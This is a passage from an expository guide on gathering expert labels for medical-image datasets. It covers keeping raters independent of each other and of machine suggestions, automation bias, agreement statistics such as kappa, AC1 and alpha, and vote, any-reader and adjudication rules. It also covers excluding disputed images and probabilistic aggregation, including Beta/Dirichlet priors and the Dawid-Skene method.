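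Seeing an earlier diagnosis can lead an expert to repeat it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainee radiologists graded 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis without seeing the grades in the public collection that supplied the images. None of the 50 knees was borderline according to those grades. The researchers added ten X-rays, chosen to include more borderline cases, so that the panel would not assume that every knee was either healthy or diseased. After discussion, the panel called 23 of the original 50 borderline. The extra images may have made the panel slightly more likely to do so, but a panel that had seen the public grades might simply have confirmed them.

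Showing experts other details, such as a patient's age or symptoms, can make a diagnosis more accurate, which helps when the team wants the best available estimate of a hidden fact. If the team wants to know how much can be learned from the image alone, the experts should see nothing else.

Collins and colleagues showed each person 27 images, two of which were repeats. Repeating an image within a session is a good check on attention, but the expert may remember the earlier answer. Repeating images some weeks later measures each expert's consistency better.

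The ratings file should contain one row per rating, with codes for the expert and the image, the answer, the date and time, the image's position in the session and the version of the instructions. If somebody changes a definition halfway through, the team can then find the ratings made before the change.

### Keeping the experts from each other's answers

Ratings need to be independent in two senses. The experts should not see each other's answers, and they should not see a machine's suggestion.

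The three experts from the previous section, who are each right 80 percent of the time, show the reason for the first rule. If they make mistakes independently, all three agree on 52 percent of images and their majority vote is right on 89.6 percent. If the second and third always copy the first, they agree on every image, but the vote is right on only 80 percent. Copying therefore makes the labels worse while making the panel look better. Real experts copy much less than this, but any copying has the same two effects.

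Discussion can still be useful if the software saves and locks everyone's first answers beforehand. Answers can also leak in less obvious ways, such as through a file name, a progress list that shows which images a colleague has flagged, or a supervisor's remark between sessions.

### Keeping out the machine's suggestion

Many teams now use a program to label the images first and ask experts only to correct its mistakes. This can save a lot of time, but in several recent experiments people tended to leave the program's labels unchanged.

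*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a program's marks and once without. Half the scans had at least one false mark. The three least experienced radiologists rated an aneurysm "certainly not present" at the falsely marked spots 63 percent of the time without the marks, but only 23 percent of the time with them. For three more experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 60 to 47 percent, which could be chance, and for the three most experienced it stayed at 63 percent.

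Experience does not always give this much protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Even the least experienced were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct. Accuracy fell to 20 percent among the least experienced and 46 percent among the most experienced when it was wrong. This comparison exaggerates the harm, since correct suggestions probably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone.

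For a single reader, the help may be worth the risk. In Kim's study, the least experienced readers found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without the marks and all of them with the marks. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025) compared people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw a program's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the program was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects were the same for every program, feedback would improve overall accuracy whenever the program was right on more than about 26 percent of images. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, so their threshold would be about 42 percent.

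When the members of a panel all see the same suggestion, they are drawn towards the same mistakes. People who checked figures for Beck and colleagues caught 82 percent of misspelt numbers but only 31 percent of the errors they had to apply the rules of the task to find. If three such people check a figure independently, a majority will catch a rule-based error only 23 percent of the time, so voting makes the result worse, as it did for the hard images in the previous section. In Beck and colleagues' study, a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference, and people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

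Shared suggestions also inflate agreement. When the three retina specialists in the study by Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues marked lesions by hand, the area that two of them both marked was on average only 16 percent of the area that either marked. One of them and two junior colleagues later corrected a program's outlines on 16 of the photographs, and the figure rose to 71 percent. More than 90 percent of the lesions came straight from the program. The change of people and images may account for some of the rise, but people who leave the same outline unchanged will agree even if it is wrong.

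In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how showing people a model's suggestions affects the model's score. They asked online workers to choose themes for excerpts from recorded conversations. Only 8 percent of the themes that the language model GPT-4 chose were also chosen independently by all five people who read the excerpt without suggestions. The figure was 38 percent when the screen highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. Another version listed the suggestions under the excerpt. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 against the majority answers of people who had seen that list, compared with 0.47 against the answers of people who had seen no suggestions. The suggestions did not save the workers any time. These workers were non-specialists reading text, so the size of the effect may be different for experts labelling images.

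*KnowVis* met the first condition for independence but not the second, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Three people rated each picture without seeing one another's scores, but the screen showed them the findings of an automated judge, a program that had checked the picture against a list of facts. Before any review, all three gave the same score 57 percent of the time. The highest and lowest scores differed by one level in 30 percent of cases and by more in 13 percent.

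The agreement among the three raters is therefore hard to interpret. If they all read that a picture has failed a factual check, they have the same reason to lower their overall satisfaction ratings. This should affect their image quality ratings less, since the instructions told them to disregard factual mistakes. Hiding the judge's findings for a random half of the pictures would have shown how much of the agreement came from those findings.

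Some teams have limited the problem. *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* (2026) first compared a program's outlines of air spaces in the skull with expert-corrected versions of the same outlines. During revision, the team judged this comparison biased and had two experts outline 18 cases from scratch, without seeing the program's outlines or each other's. By contrast, *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) describes a system for labelling eye photographs in which experts always start from the program's answer, and reports that nobody has yet measured how often they confirm a wrong answer.

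If a team needs machine suggestions, it can ask each rater for an unaided answer first, then show the suggestion and let the rater revise, saving the answers from before and after. Baltay and colleagues did this with 51 school students who labelled the knee X-rays. The first answers can serve as independent ratings, and the changes show how strongly the suggestions influence raters. Asking for an unaided answer first loses much of the time that suggestions save, so a team might have raters correct suggestions for most of the training images and collect unaided ratings for every test image.

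### Before the first image

The team should have settled the following:

1. A written definition of each answer, with example images on both sides of every boundary and a rule for answers that overlap.
2. The answer format, the meaning of each point on any scale, and what an unsure expert should do.
3. The result of a pilot, and a qualification test that does not penalise honest disagreement.
4. The zoom, contrast and drawing tools, and which case details the experts will see.
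5. A separate random order for each expert, and a set of images to repeat some weeks later.
6. Software that locks each first answer before anyone sees a colleague's rating or a machine's suggestion.
7. A file with one row per rating, including the expert, the time, the version of the instructions and any suggestion on the screen.
8. The rule for handling disagreements, written down before anyone knows which images will cause them.

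## Measuring disagreement and settling it by vote or discussion

Once the software has locked every expert's first answer, the team can measure how much the experts disagree and then derive a reference label for each image. The team's choices in both steps can change the result considerably, even with the same ratings.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the percentage of images on which two experts give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it can be high simply because one answer is very common. The table below describes two sets of 100 images, one in which experts rarely report the feature and one in which they report it half the time.

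| | Rare feature | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "absent" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "present" | 2 | 46 |
| Only expert A says "present" | 4 | 4 |
| Only expert B says "present" | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

When the feature is rare, each expert says "present" on 6 images and "absent" on 94. If they had scattered those answers at random, both would have said "absent" on 0.94 × 0.94 of the images and "present" on 0.06 × 0.06, which adds up to 88.7 percent agreement without anybody looking at a picture. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the experts used:

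kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the rare feature this gives (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. For the common feature, chance agreement is only 0.5, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.84. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance. It can be negative even when raw agreement is high, as in one of the examples in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. If our two experts had both said "absent" on 92 images and never both said "present" about the same image, kappa would be −0.04.

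Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low kappa is a useful warning. Of the ten images that at least one expert marked "present", both experts marked only two. Despite the 92 percent agreement, a team training a program to find the feature would have very few agreed examples of it.

Kappa is less useful for comparing different collections of images, because it depends on how common the feature is. Suppose each expert spots the feature in 90 percent of the images that contain it, wrongly reports it in 5 percent of those that don't, and makes mistakes independently of the other experts. If half the images contain the feature, the experts' raw agreement is 86 percent and kappa is 0.72. If only 5 percent contain it, kappa falls to 0.41, even though the experts are just as skilled and their raw agreement rises to 90 percent.

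*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* suggests an alternative called Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and depends less on how rare the feature is. For the data in the table, AC1 would be 0.91 for the rare feature, where the experts agreed on almost no "present" labels, and 0.84 for the common one, where they agreed on 46. Readers may not expect the rare feature to score higher. The usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "fair" and "moderate", do not apply to AC1.

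A study should publish the four counts, because no single coefficient replaces them. It can also report agreement separately for each answer. When one expert answered "present" for the rare feature, the other agreed 33 percent of the time (4 of 12 answers), compared with 96 percent for "absent". For the common feature, both figures are 92 percent.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For these two sets it also comes to 0.29 and 0.84. It has the advantage of handling any number of experts, including panels in which different people rated different images. For ordered answers, such as disease grades, weighted versions of kappa count a large disagreement as worse than a small one. Quadratic weighting, which uses the square of the distance between grades, usually gives a higher number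 than plain kappa, so the two are not comparable.

### How often experts agree with themselves

When a team shows experts some images twice, it can estimate how much of the experts' disagreement comes from each person's own inconsistency. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) did this with photographs of hardware from data centres. Eight graduate students in engineering labelled the main object in each photograph as one of 24 kinds of part, such as a memory module or a power supply, or as "none".

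Two annotators chose the same class on 74.0 percent of 1,057 images. When annotators were shown an image they had already labelled, usually about 200 tasks later, they repeated their earlier choice on 84.0 percent of 500 images. The kappas were 0.72 and 0.83, close to the raw percentages because people choosing among 25 answers seldom agree by chance.

If all the annotators had the same habits, two of them would agree about as often as one person does with themselves. So of the 26 points of disagreement, roughly 16 come from people's own inconsistency and 10 from differences between people. The split is only rough because the repeated images were not the same ones that two people had rated, and some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers. The annotators also saw class suggestions from computer models, which probably raised both agreement rates, but the researchers deliberately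 included many images that the models disagreed about, which lowered them.

In 56 percent of the disagreements, one annotator named one of the 24 parts and the other answered "none". The share of "none" answers ranged from 5.5 to 31.0 percent across the annotators' accounts. People who differ this much probably disagree more about what belongs in the collection than about what they see.

Self-agreement also helps to locate a problem with a definition. The annotators marked whether another object or the edge of the photograph hid part of the hardware, which the manual defined as about a fifth or more of it. Alpha was 0.56 when the same person answered twice and 0.17 between two people. Individuals were fairly consistent, so much of the disagreement probably came from people using different thresholds. Showing annotators more example images near the threshold would help more than adding annotators.

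### Three rules for a reference label

A team can settle disagreements by majority vote or by the any-reader rule, which labels a feature "present" if at least one expert reported it. It can also use adjudication, in which experts who disagree see each other's reasons and rate the image again, or another expert decides.

A majority vote cancels out one person's mistake, whether they missed something or saw something that wasn't there. But weaker experts can make the result worse, as in the earlier examples with generalists. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, the majority vote of three readers was better than the best reader alone only when all three had similar skill.

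A majority vote can't settle a tie, though, and Lobandi and colleagues had 286 ties because they often had only two answers for an image. One of the researchers cast a third vote on 214 of them without seeing the earlier answers. In 67 cases this vote matched neither annotator's answer, which left a three-way split. That can easily happen when there are 25 possible answers.

The any-reader rule, which labels a feature present if at least one reader reports it, suits features that readers often miss but rarely report by mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture, and each of three radiologists independently spots 60 percent of the fractures. If each also reports a fracture on 2 percent of the healthy X-rays, a majority vote correctly labels 32 of the 50 fractures and mislabels one healthy X-ray. The any-reader rule correctly labels 47 fractures but mislabels 56 healthy X-rays, so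 more than half of its "present" labels are wrong. If the radiologists report a fracture on only 0.2 percent of healthy X-rays, the rule still correctly labels 47 fractures and mislabels only 6 healthy X-rays.

Adjudication can correct both kinds of mistake, but it takes more of the experts' time and makes their judgements less independent. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, reviewed 318 medical studies that relied on expert panels. In 33 percent of them, the experts worked separately and the researchers combined their answers or left out disputed cases. In 27 percent, the panel discussed every case from the start, so there were no independent answers for measuring agreement. In 11 percent, the panel discussed only the disputed cases, and in 8 percent, disputed cases went to another expert. In the remaining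 21 percent, the reviewers could not tell how the panel had decided.

### Comparing the rules on chest X-rays

In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested which rule gives the most repeatable labels. Two separate panels, one of four radiologists and one of five, labelled the same 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. Three randomly chosen members of each panel read each X-ray for six findings. The researchers had chosen the X-rays so that each finding would appear more often than in ordinary practice.

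The radiologists first worked alone. Each panel then discussed its own disagreements in writing on a website, where members could read one another's labels and comments without knowing who had written them. They took turns in a random order for up to two rounds, after which a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. One panel continued for up to three more rounds, but most of the changes happened in the first two.

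The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the two panels. The "one radiologist" column compares one random member from each panel, and the remaining columns compare the panels' combined labels.

| Finding | One radiologist | Majority vote | Any-reader rule | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (cloudy patch in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
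| Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

A majority vote was more repeatable than a single radiologist for every finding, but the best rule for settling a disagreement depended on its cause. Duggan and colleagues identified three causes: one radiologist misses something, radiologists apply different thresholds, or they see the same thing but call it by different names.

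Disagreements about fractures came almost entirely from radiologists missing them. When one radiologist pointed out a thin crack in a rib, the others usually accepted it at once. If only one person saw the crack, a majority vote discards it, while the any-reader rule keeps it. The any-reader rule did as well as discussion for fractures (0.75 against 0.74), and nobody had to read the X-ray again. It also had a small lead for pneumothorax, which is easy to miss too.

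Fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart come in degrees, so radiologists can see the same thing and disagree about whether it counts. For these findings, the any-reader rule lets the most lenient member of each panel decide. Discussion helped most with fluid, raising alpha from 0.30 to 0.44, and the panels ended up labelling most of the disputed X-rays "absent". With enlarged hearts, discussion added little to the majority vote. In one case, a radiologist who was outvoted two to one measured the ratio of heart width to chest width and convinced the other two. A written cut-off for this ratio might have prevented the disagreement.

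Disagreements about cloudy patches were mostly about what to call them. One panel was divided between "opacity" and "edema" on 51 X-rays. After discussion, it chose opacity alone on 20, edema alone on 11, both on 15 and neither on 5. For opacity, a majority vote was as repeatable as discussion, but the any-reader rule was no better than a single radiologist, because it accepts any name that one person proposes.

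Nodules involved all three problems, and agreement on them fell from 0.37 to 0.33 after discussion. One panel had often changed its answer from "absent" to "hedge", an option for doubtful cases that the researchers counted as "present". The fall may therefore be due more to this way of counting than to the discussion itself.

Duggan and colleagues recommend the any-reader rule for fractures and, less strongly, for pneumothorax. For fluid and enlarged hearts, they recommend clear written cut-offs and discussion. For opacities and nodules, they think a majority vote may be enough but the team may need another kind of scan.

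The researchers had no CT scans to check whether the labels were right, so these recommendations are based on whether a second panel would produce the same labels. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table could easily be due to chance. But the large differences are consistent with what the radiologists wrote to each other, which makes the proposed causes more convincing than the numbers alone would.

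### What discussion finds that a vote misses

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a study of diabetic retinopathy, also reports that discussion revealed disease that a majority vote had missed. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 eye photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they all agreed. Of the photographs, 1,813 were clear enough to grade fully.

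The final labels rated 210 photographs "moderate" or worse. Working alone, each specialist had identified between 74 and 82 percent of these, and a majority vote of the three would have identified 88 percent. The specialists identified the other 25 photographs (12 percent) only through discussion. In 22 of them, the majority had originally seen no disease.

Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs and made it more severe on 97 of them. The effect was largest for mild disease. Of the 125 photographs finally graded "mild", the majority had first graded 58 as "no disease". The signs of mild disease are tiny bulges in blood vessels, which are easy to overlook. This fits the pattern for fractures, in which one person sees something small and the others accept it once they know where to look.

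Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority vote differed from the specialists' final label. The most common reasons for the difference were a missed bulge (36 percent), confusion over whether a mark was real or an artefact such as dust on the lens (20 percent), and disagreement over whether a spot was a bulge or a small haemorrhage (16 percent). Disagreement over bulge or haemorrhage can change the grade from "mild" to "moderate" even when everyone sees the same spot.

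The discussions also showed the specialists that they had been using different rules, which a vote could not have revealed. Fatty deposits near the centre of the retina can indicate swelling that needs treatment. Under the protocol, deposits counted if they were within one disc diameter of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), but some specialists had been counting those within two. The discussions led the panel to define several grades more precisely, and all three specialists said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than they would in everyday practice.

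Discussing every image in a large collection would cost far too much. Krause and colleagues trained their program on about 1.6 million photographs with ordinary labels and used labels settled by discussion for only 3,737 others. They used this small set to choose between versions of the program, for example to decide how detailed the input images should be.

Better labels made it easier to see which changes to the program helped. The researchers tested it at different image resolutions and measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For mild or worse disease, more detailed images seemed to raise the area by only about 0.01 when a majority vote set the test labels. With labels settled by discussion, it rose from 0.952 to 0.984. The majority had missed many of the tiny bulges that the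 extra detail revealed, which would explain the difference.

The final program reached 0.986 for moderate or worse disease, up from 0.942 for an earlier one. We can't credit the discussions with all of that gain, because the final program also had a newer design and was trained on more images and sharper ones.

The same people produced both the first answers and the final labels, as in the study by Sampson and colleagues, so the majority vote's figure of 88 percent warrants some caution. If a persuasive specialist had talked the other two into seeing bulges that were not there, the study would have counted this as disease that the vote had missed. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different panels as a next step.

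### The case against discussion

The main objection to discussion is that people may defer to a colleague without being convinced. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from Scotland, each read by two people. The second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader who had more experience than they did, and less likely to agree with one who had less. If they had judged independently, how often two readers agreed should not have depended on which of them read first.

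Some panels require dissenters to accept the majority's answer. In *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*, seven panellists chose between no pneumonia and three types of it. If no answer had at least four votes, panellists in the minority had to choose again from the answers the majority was still considering. A panellist who strongly objected could send the others a written argument. If the majority had not changed its mind within seven days, the dissenter was "forced" to conform. This is a sensible way to finish a study on time, but it reaches "consensus" by vote.

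Even without such rules, a panel can easily reach complete agreement. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, three sleep technologists used charts of brain activity and other signals to decide which stage of sleep each half-minute showed. They then met to discuss 30 of the half-minutes on which they had disagreed. All 30 discussions ended in unanimous agreement, although the technologists could have declared a case impossible to settle.

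The outcome of discussion often differed from the majority vote, with a kappa of 0.54 between the two. Kappa between each technologist's original answers and the final decisions was 0.63, 0.50 and 0.02, so one technologist had agreed with the final decisions only about as often as expected by chance. That person may have learned a great deal from the others or may simply have stopped arguing. We can't determine which from the labels alone, but we might from a transcript of the discussion. Transcripts can also be used to train less experienced raters.

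Unanimous answers can be unstable even when the experts haven't discussed them. In *Repeatability of radiographic assessments for feline hip dysplasia*, three observers, working separately, each scored X-rays of 196 cat hips twice. They were unanimous on 93 hips the first time. Of those 93 hips, they disagreed on 27 at the second reading and unanimously gave a different score to another 6. So about a third of the original unanimous scores were not repeated.

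A different panel may also reach a different consensus. Both of Duggan and colleagues' panels discussed a possible pneumothorax on the same X-ray, and one decided it was present while the other decided it was absent. After discussion, one panel still reported more of every finding except fractures. A low rate of disagreement also doesn't show that the labels are accurate. In *Node-RADS in cervical cancer*, a senior and a junior group read scans of 439 patients to see whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The junior readers disagreed about only 7 percent of patients and settled those by consensus, but tissue samples showed that their final labels had identified just 55 percent of the patients whose cancer had spread, compared with 76 percent for the senior group.

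There is good evidence that a panel's consensus does not depend mostly on its most forceful member, because separate panels can reach very similar grades. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels discussed eye photographs through an online tool. Their final grades agreed closely with those of an earlier panel that had met in person, with quadratically weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. However, quadratic weighting gives little weight to small differences, and retinopathy has an established grading scale, which many other tasks lack.

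Voting can be just as repeatable. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) had experienced readers grade photographs of 129 eyes under three systems: a single reader, two readers with a senior colleague to settle disputes, and a majority vote. They then repeated each system from the beginning. The majority vote gave the highest weighted kappa, but it left 11 percent of the images ungradable, against 1.5 percent for each of the other systems. Its higher kappa may therefore be partly due to the loss of difficult images. Domalpally and colleagues preferred to have a senior colleague settle disputes between two readers.

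Discussion seems worthwhile when experts overlook small things or are using different rules. Anonymous comments and a random speaking order should limit the influence of senior experts, and letting the panel leave a case unsettled removes some of the pressure to agree. The most informative safeguard is to have a second panel discuss a sample of the same images, but this is uncommon. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, notes that researchers usually adjudicate a case only once and treat the result as final.

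### When nobody writes down the rule

Gleason2019 was a competition for programs that grade prostate cancer. Its organisers published each expert's annotations for the training images, which was unusual and helpful, but they did not fully explain how they turned those annotations into the official scores. In *Processing multi-expert annotations in digital pathology*, Foucart, Debeir and Decaestecker used the published annotations to find out how much the missing details mattered.

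Three to six pathologists outlined the glands in each of 244 small tissue samples and gave each outlined area a Gleason grade. A sample's overall score is the sum of its two main grades. The competition did not specify how large an area had to be for its grade to count as one of the two. Pathologists normally judge this by eye.

Foucart and colleagues tried two reasonable rules for turning an expert's outlines into a score. One adds the two grades that cover the most area, however small the second area is. The other counts the most widespread grade twice if the next covers less than half as much area. A sample that is mostly grade 4 with a small area of grade 3 scores 4 + 3 = 7 under the first rule and 4 + 4 = 8 under the second. With the same outlines, the average kappa between the expert with the most annotations and the other experts was 0.37 under the first rule and 0.52 under the second.

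The method of combining the experts' annotations also slightly changed which experts appeared to agree best with the "ground truth". The competition used an algorithm called STAPLE, which estimates the most likely answer and each expert's reliability at the same time, while some later teams took a simple majority vote. Removing each expert's own annotations from the consensus before scoring that expert made a larger difference, lowering one expert's kappa with the STAPLE consensus from 0.67 to 0.46 and another's from 0.71 to 0.65.

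Combining experts' answers can also produce an answer that none of them gave. Under the half-area rule, four experts' outlines of one sample produced scores of 6, 6, 8 and 2, but combining the outlines by either STAPLE or majority vote produced a score of 4. This can happen because both methods combine the grades at each point in the image, and the score is then calculated from the combined grades. One of the four sets of outlines also contained an obvious error.

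Such errors were common. In 185 of the 1,171 sets of outlines, or about 16 percent, an expert had not closed an outline properly, so the software treated the gland inside it as background. Most of these came from one expert. Foucart and colleagues found only one other publication that mentioned the problem. They could not check whether it also affected the annotations for the images used to rank the competitors, because the organisers had not released them.

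Teams that later used the Gleason2019 collection chose their reference labels in different ways. Some used STAPLE or a majority vote, one relied on a single expert, who turned out to agree least with the others, and one kept a probability for each grade instead of a single label. Their results are therefore not directly comparable, even though they all trained or tested on the same collection.

A team can avoid most of this by publishing each expert's original ratings, the code that combines them and the resulting labels. If it cannot publish the ratings, it should at least describe the rule for combining them, including what happens to ties and unresolved cases, precisely enough for someone else to apply it.

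### Leaving out the disputed images

Some teams deal with disagreement by scoring a program only on images that all the experts agreed on. These labels are probably more reliable, but the images are also easier, so the program will usually look better than it is. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this for that reason.

For *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (2026), by Liu, Huang and colleagues, screening workers in eastern Taiwan photographed the mouths of 602 people. A program marked any lesions it found as green, yellow or red, where red meant that the person should see a specialist. Three specialists separately reviewed 4,283 usable photographs, then met to settle their disagreements. Liu, Huang and colleagues report results both with and without the disputed cases.

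The specialists agreed completely in 97.5 percent of cases before they met. The figure is this high mainly because they all saw no lesion in 3,898 of the photographs, or 91 percent. By the study's counts, they agreed on 485 lesions and disagreed on 112, so when at least one of them saw a lesion, they agreed about 81 percent of the time. They could also see the program's answers while they worked, which may have increased their agreement.

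| Red flags | Agreed cases only | All cases, after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the specialists confirmed | 10 | 12 |
| False alarms | 12 | 56 |
| High-risk lesions not flagged red | 4 | 4 |
| Share of red flags that were correct | 45.5% | 17.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.6% | 98.5% |

Nearly half of the program's red flags were correct on the agreed cases. Including the disputed cases lowered the figure to about one in six, because the specialists had disagreed about the lesions in 44 of the 56 false alarms. A clinic that used the first figure to plan its appointments would have had far too few. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because it depends mostly on the thousands of photographs with no lesion, which both calculations include. Liu and colleagues treat the lower figure as their main result.

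Classifiers of ordinary objects also score higher on images whose annotators agreed. The best classifier that Lobandi and colleagues trained on photographs of data-centre hardware was right on 65.0 percent of all the test images but on 77.1 percent of those on which two annotators had agreed. Part of this gain is probably real, because a wrong label makes a correct answer count as an error, and agreed labels are less likely to be wrong. But the agreed images are also easier, and the two effects are hard to separate.

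Leaving out difficult images also raises the measured agreement between experts. In a study by Baltay and colleagues, three readers judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, and their kappa before any discussion was 0.38. Kappa was 0.52 on the 27 X-rays left after the researchers removed those the panel had called borderline. Baltay and colleagues warn against taking the higher figure as the panel's overall reliability.

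## Turning the ratings into a distribution

A team that keeps its disputed images can give each one a reference distribution over the classes instead of a single class. The simplest distribution is the vote share, such as 4/6 for "present" when four of six experts choose it. But another six experts might have split differently, and some answers may deserve more weight than others. Statistical methods can address both problems, but they rely on assumptions that the ratings alone can't confirm.

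### How little six votes settle

The team wants to know p, the share of all qualified experts who would say "present" for one image, but has only six votes. It first has to specify a prior, which describes how plausible it considered each value of p before seeing any votes. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

The votes then make some values more plausible than others. With a uniform prior, the plausibility of each value is proportional to p⁴ × (1 − p)², with one factor of p for each "present" and one factor of 1 − p for each "absent". This curve is called a Beta distribution, and its average is easy to calculate:

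estimated share = (votes for "present" + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2) = 5/8

The uniform prior works like two extra votes, one on each side. The area under the curve to the right of 1/2 is the probability that most such experts would say "present", which is 0.77. So there is almost a one in four chance that the panel's majority view is a minority view in the profession. If 20 experts had said "present" and 10 "absent", the vote share would be the same but the probability would be 0.96.

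| Votes for "present" | Estimated share | Range that contains the true share with 95% probability | Probability that most such experts would say "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.88 | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 20 of 30 | 0.66 | 0.49 to 0.81 | 0.96 |

Even a unanimous panel of three leaves room for a profession in which only 40 percent would agree with it.

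The last column estimates what experts would say, so 0.77 is not the probability that a nodule is there. The calculation also assumes that the panel is a random sample of the profession, but six colleagues from one hospital are not. With so few votes, the prior matters. Suppose experts report the feature on about 10 percent of images, and the team divides its two extra votes accordingly, 0.2 for "present" and 1.8 for "absent". The estimated share then drops from 0.63 to 0.53 for the six experts, but only from 0.66 to 0.63 for the thirty.

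When there are more than two classes, the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the Beta. Each class gets its votes plus a small prior amount, α:

estimated share of a class = (its votes + α) ÷ (all votes + α × number of classes)

With many classes, α has to be very small. If a team choosing among 419 skin conditions sets α to 1, a condition with four of six votes gets 5/425, or 1.2 percent. If the team instead sets α to 1/419, which adds one vote in total, the same condition gets 57 percent.

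Stutz and colleagues multiply the votes by a reliability setting before adding the prior, so a high setting gives six experts the weight of a much larger panel. A reliability of 5 turns four votes against two into 20 against 10, and the probability that "present" is the majority view rises from 0.77 to 0.96. A reliability of 0.5 lowers it to 0.69.

### Estimating each expert's errors

Vote shares count a specialist and a beginner equally. If the team knew how often each was right, it could weight their answers, but measuring this seems to require the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates and the labels together. Their method works in four steps:

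1. Guess the labels. Give each image a probability of containing the feature, usually the plain vote share.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and draw up an error table for each expert, showing how often the expert says "present" when the feature is there and when it is not. An image with a probability of 0.67 counts as two-thirds of an image with the feature and one-third of an image without it. Estimate how common the feature is in the same way.
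3. Use the error tables to recalculate each image's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For each possible answer, the method multiplies how common that answer is by the probability that each expert would have responded as they did if it were true. It then divides each result by the total for all the answers, so that they add up to 1.

Suppose half of all images contain a feature, so the prior odds are even and cancel out. A specialist who is right 95 percent of the time says "yes", and two generalists who are each right 60 percent of the time say "no". If the true answer is "yes", the specialist is right and both generalists are wrong, so the probability of these ratings is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.152. If it is "no", the probability of the same ratings is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.018. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.152 ÷ (0.152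 + 0.018), or 0.89, although the majority said "no". Eight such generalists would have to say "no" before "no" became the more probable answer.

The prior odds can matter as much as the experts. If only 10 percent of images contain the feature, the same three answers give a probability of 0.48. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), work through a case in which two of three raters choose a category that applies to only 20 percent of items, and the most accurate rater disagrees. The method gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.11.

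An error table is more useful than a single accuracy figure because it can correct for a rater's habits. For example, an expert might say "present" on 95 percent of images with the feature but also on 40 percent of those without it. This expert's "present" is weak evidence, since it is only 2.4 times as likely when the feature is there as when it isn't, but their "absent" is strong evidence, since it is 12 times as likely when the feature isn't there. A rater who says "present" 90 percent of the time regardless of the image has no effect on the result.

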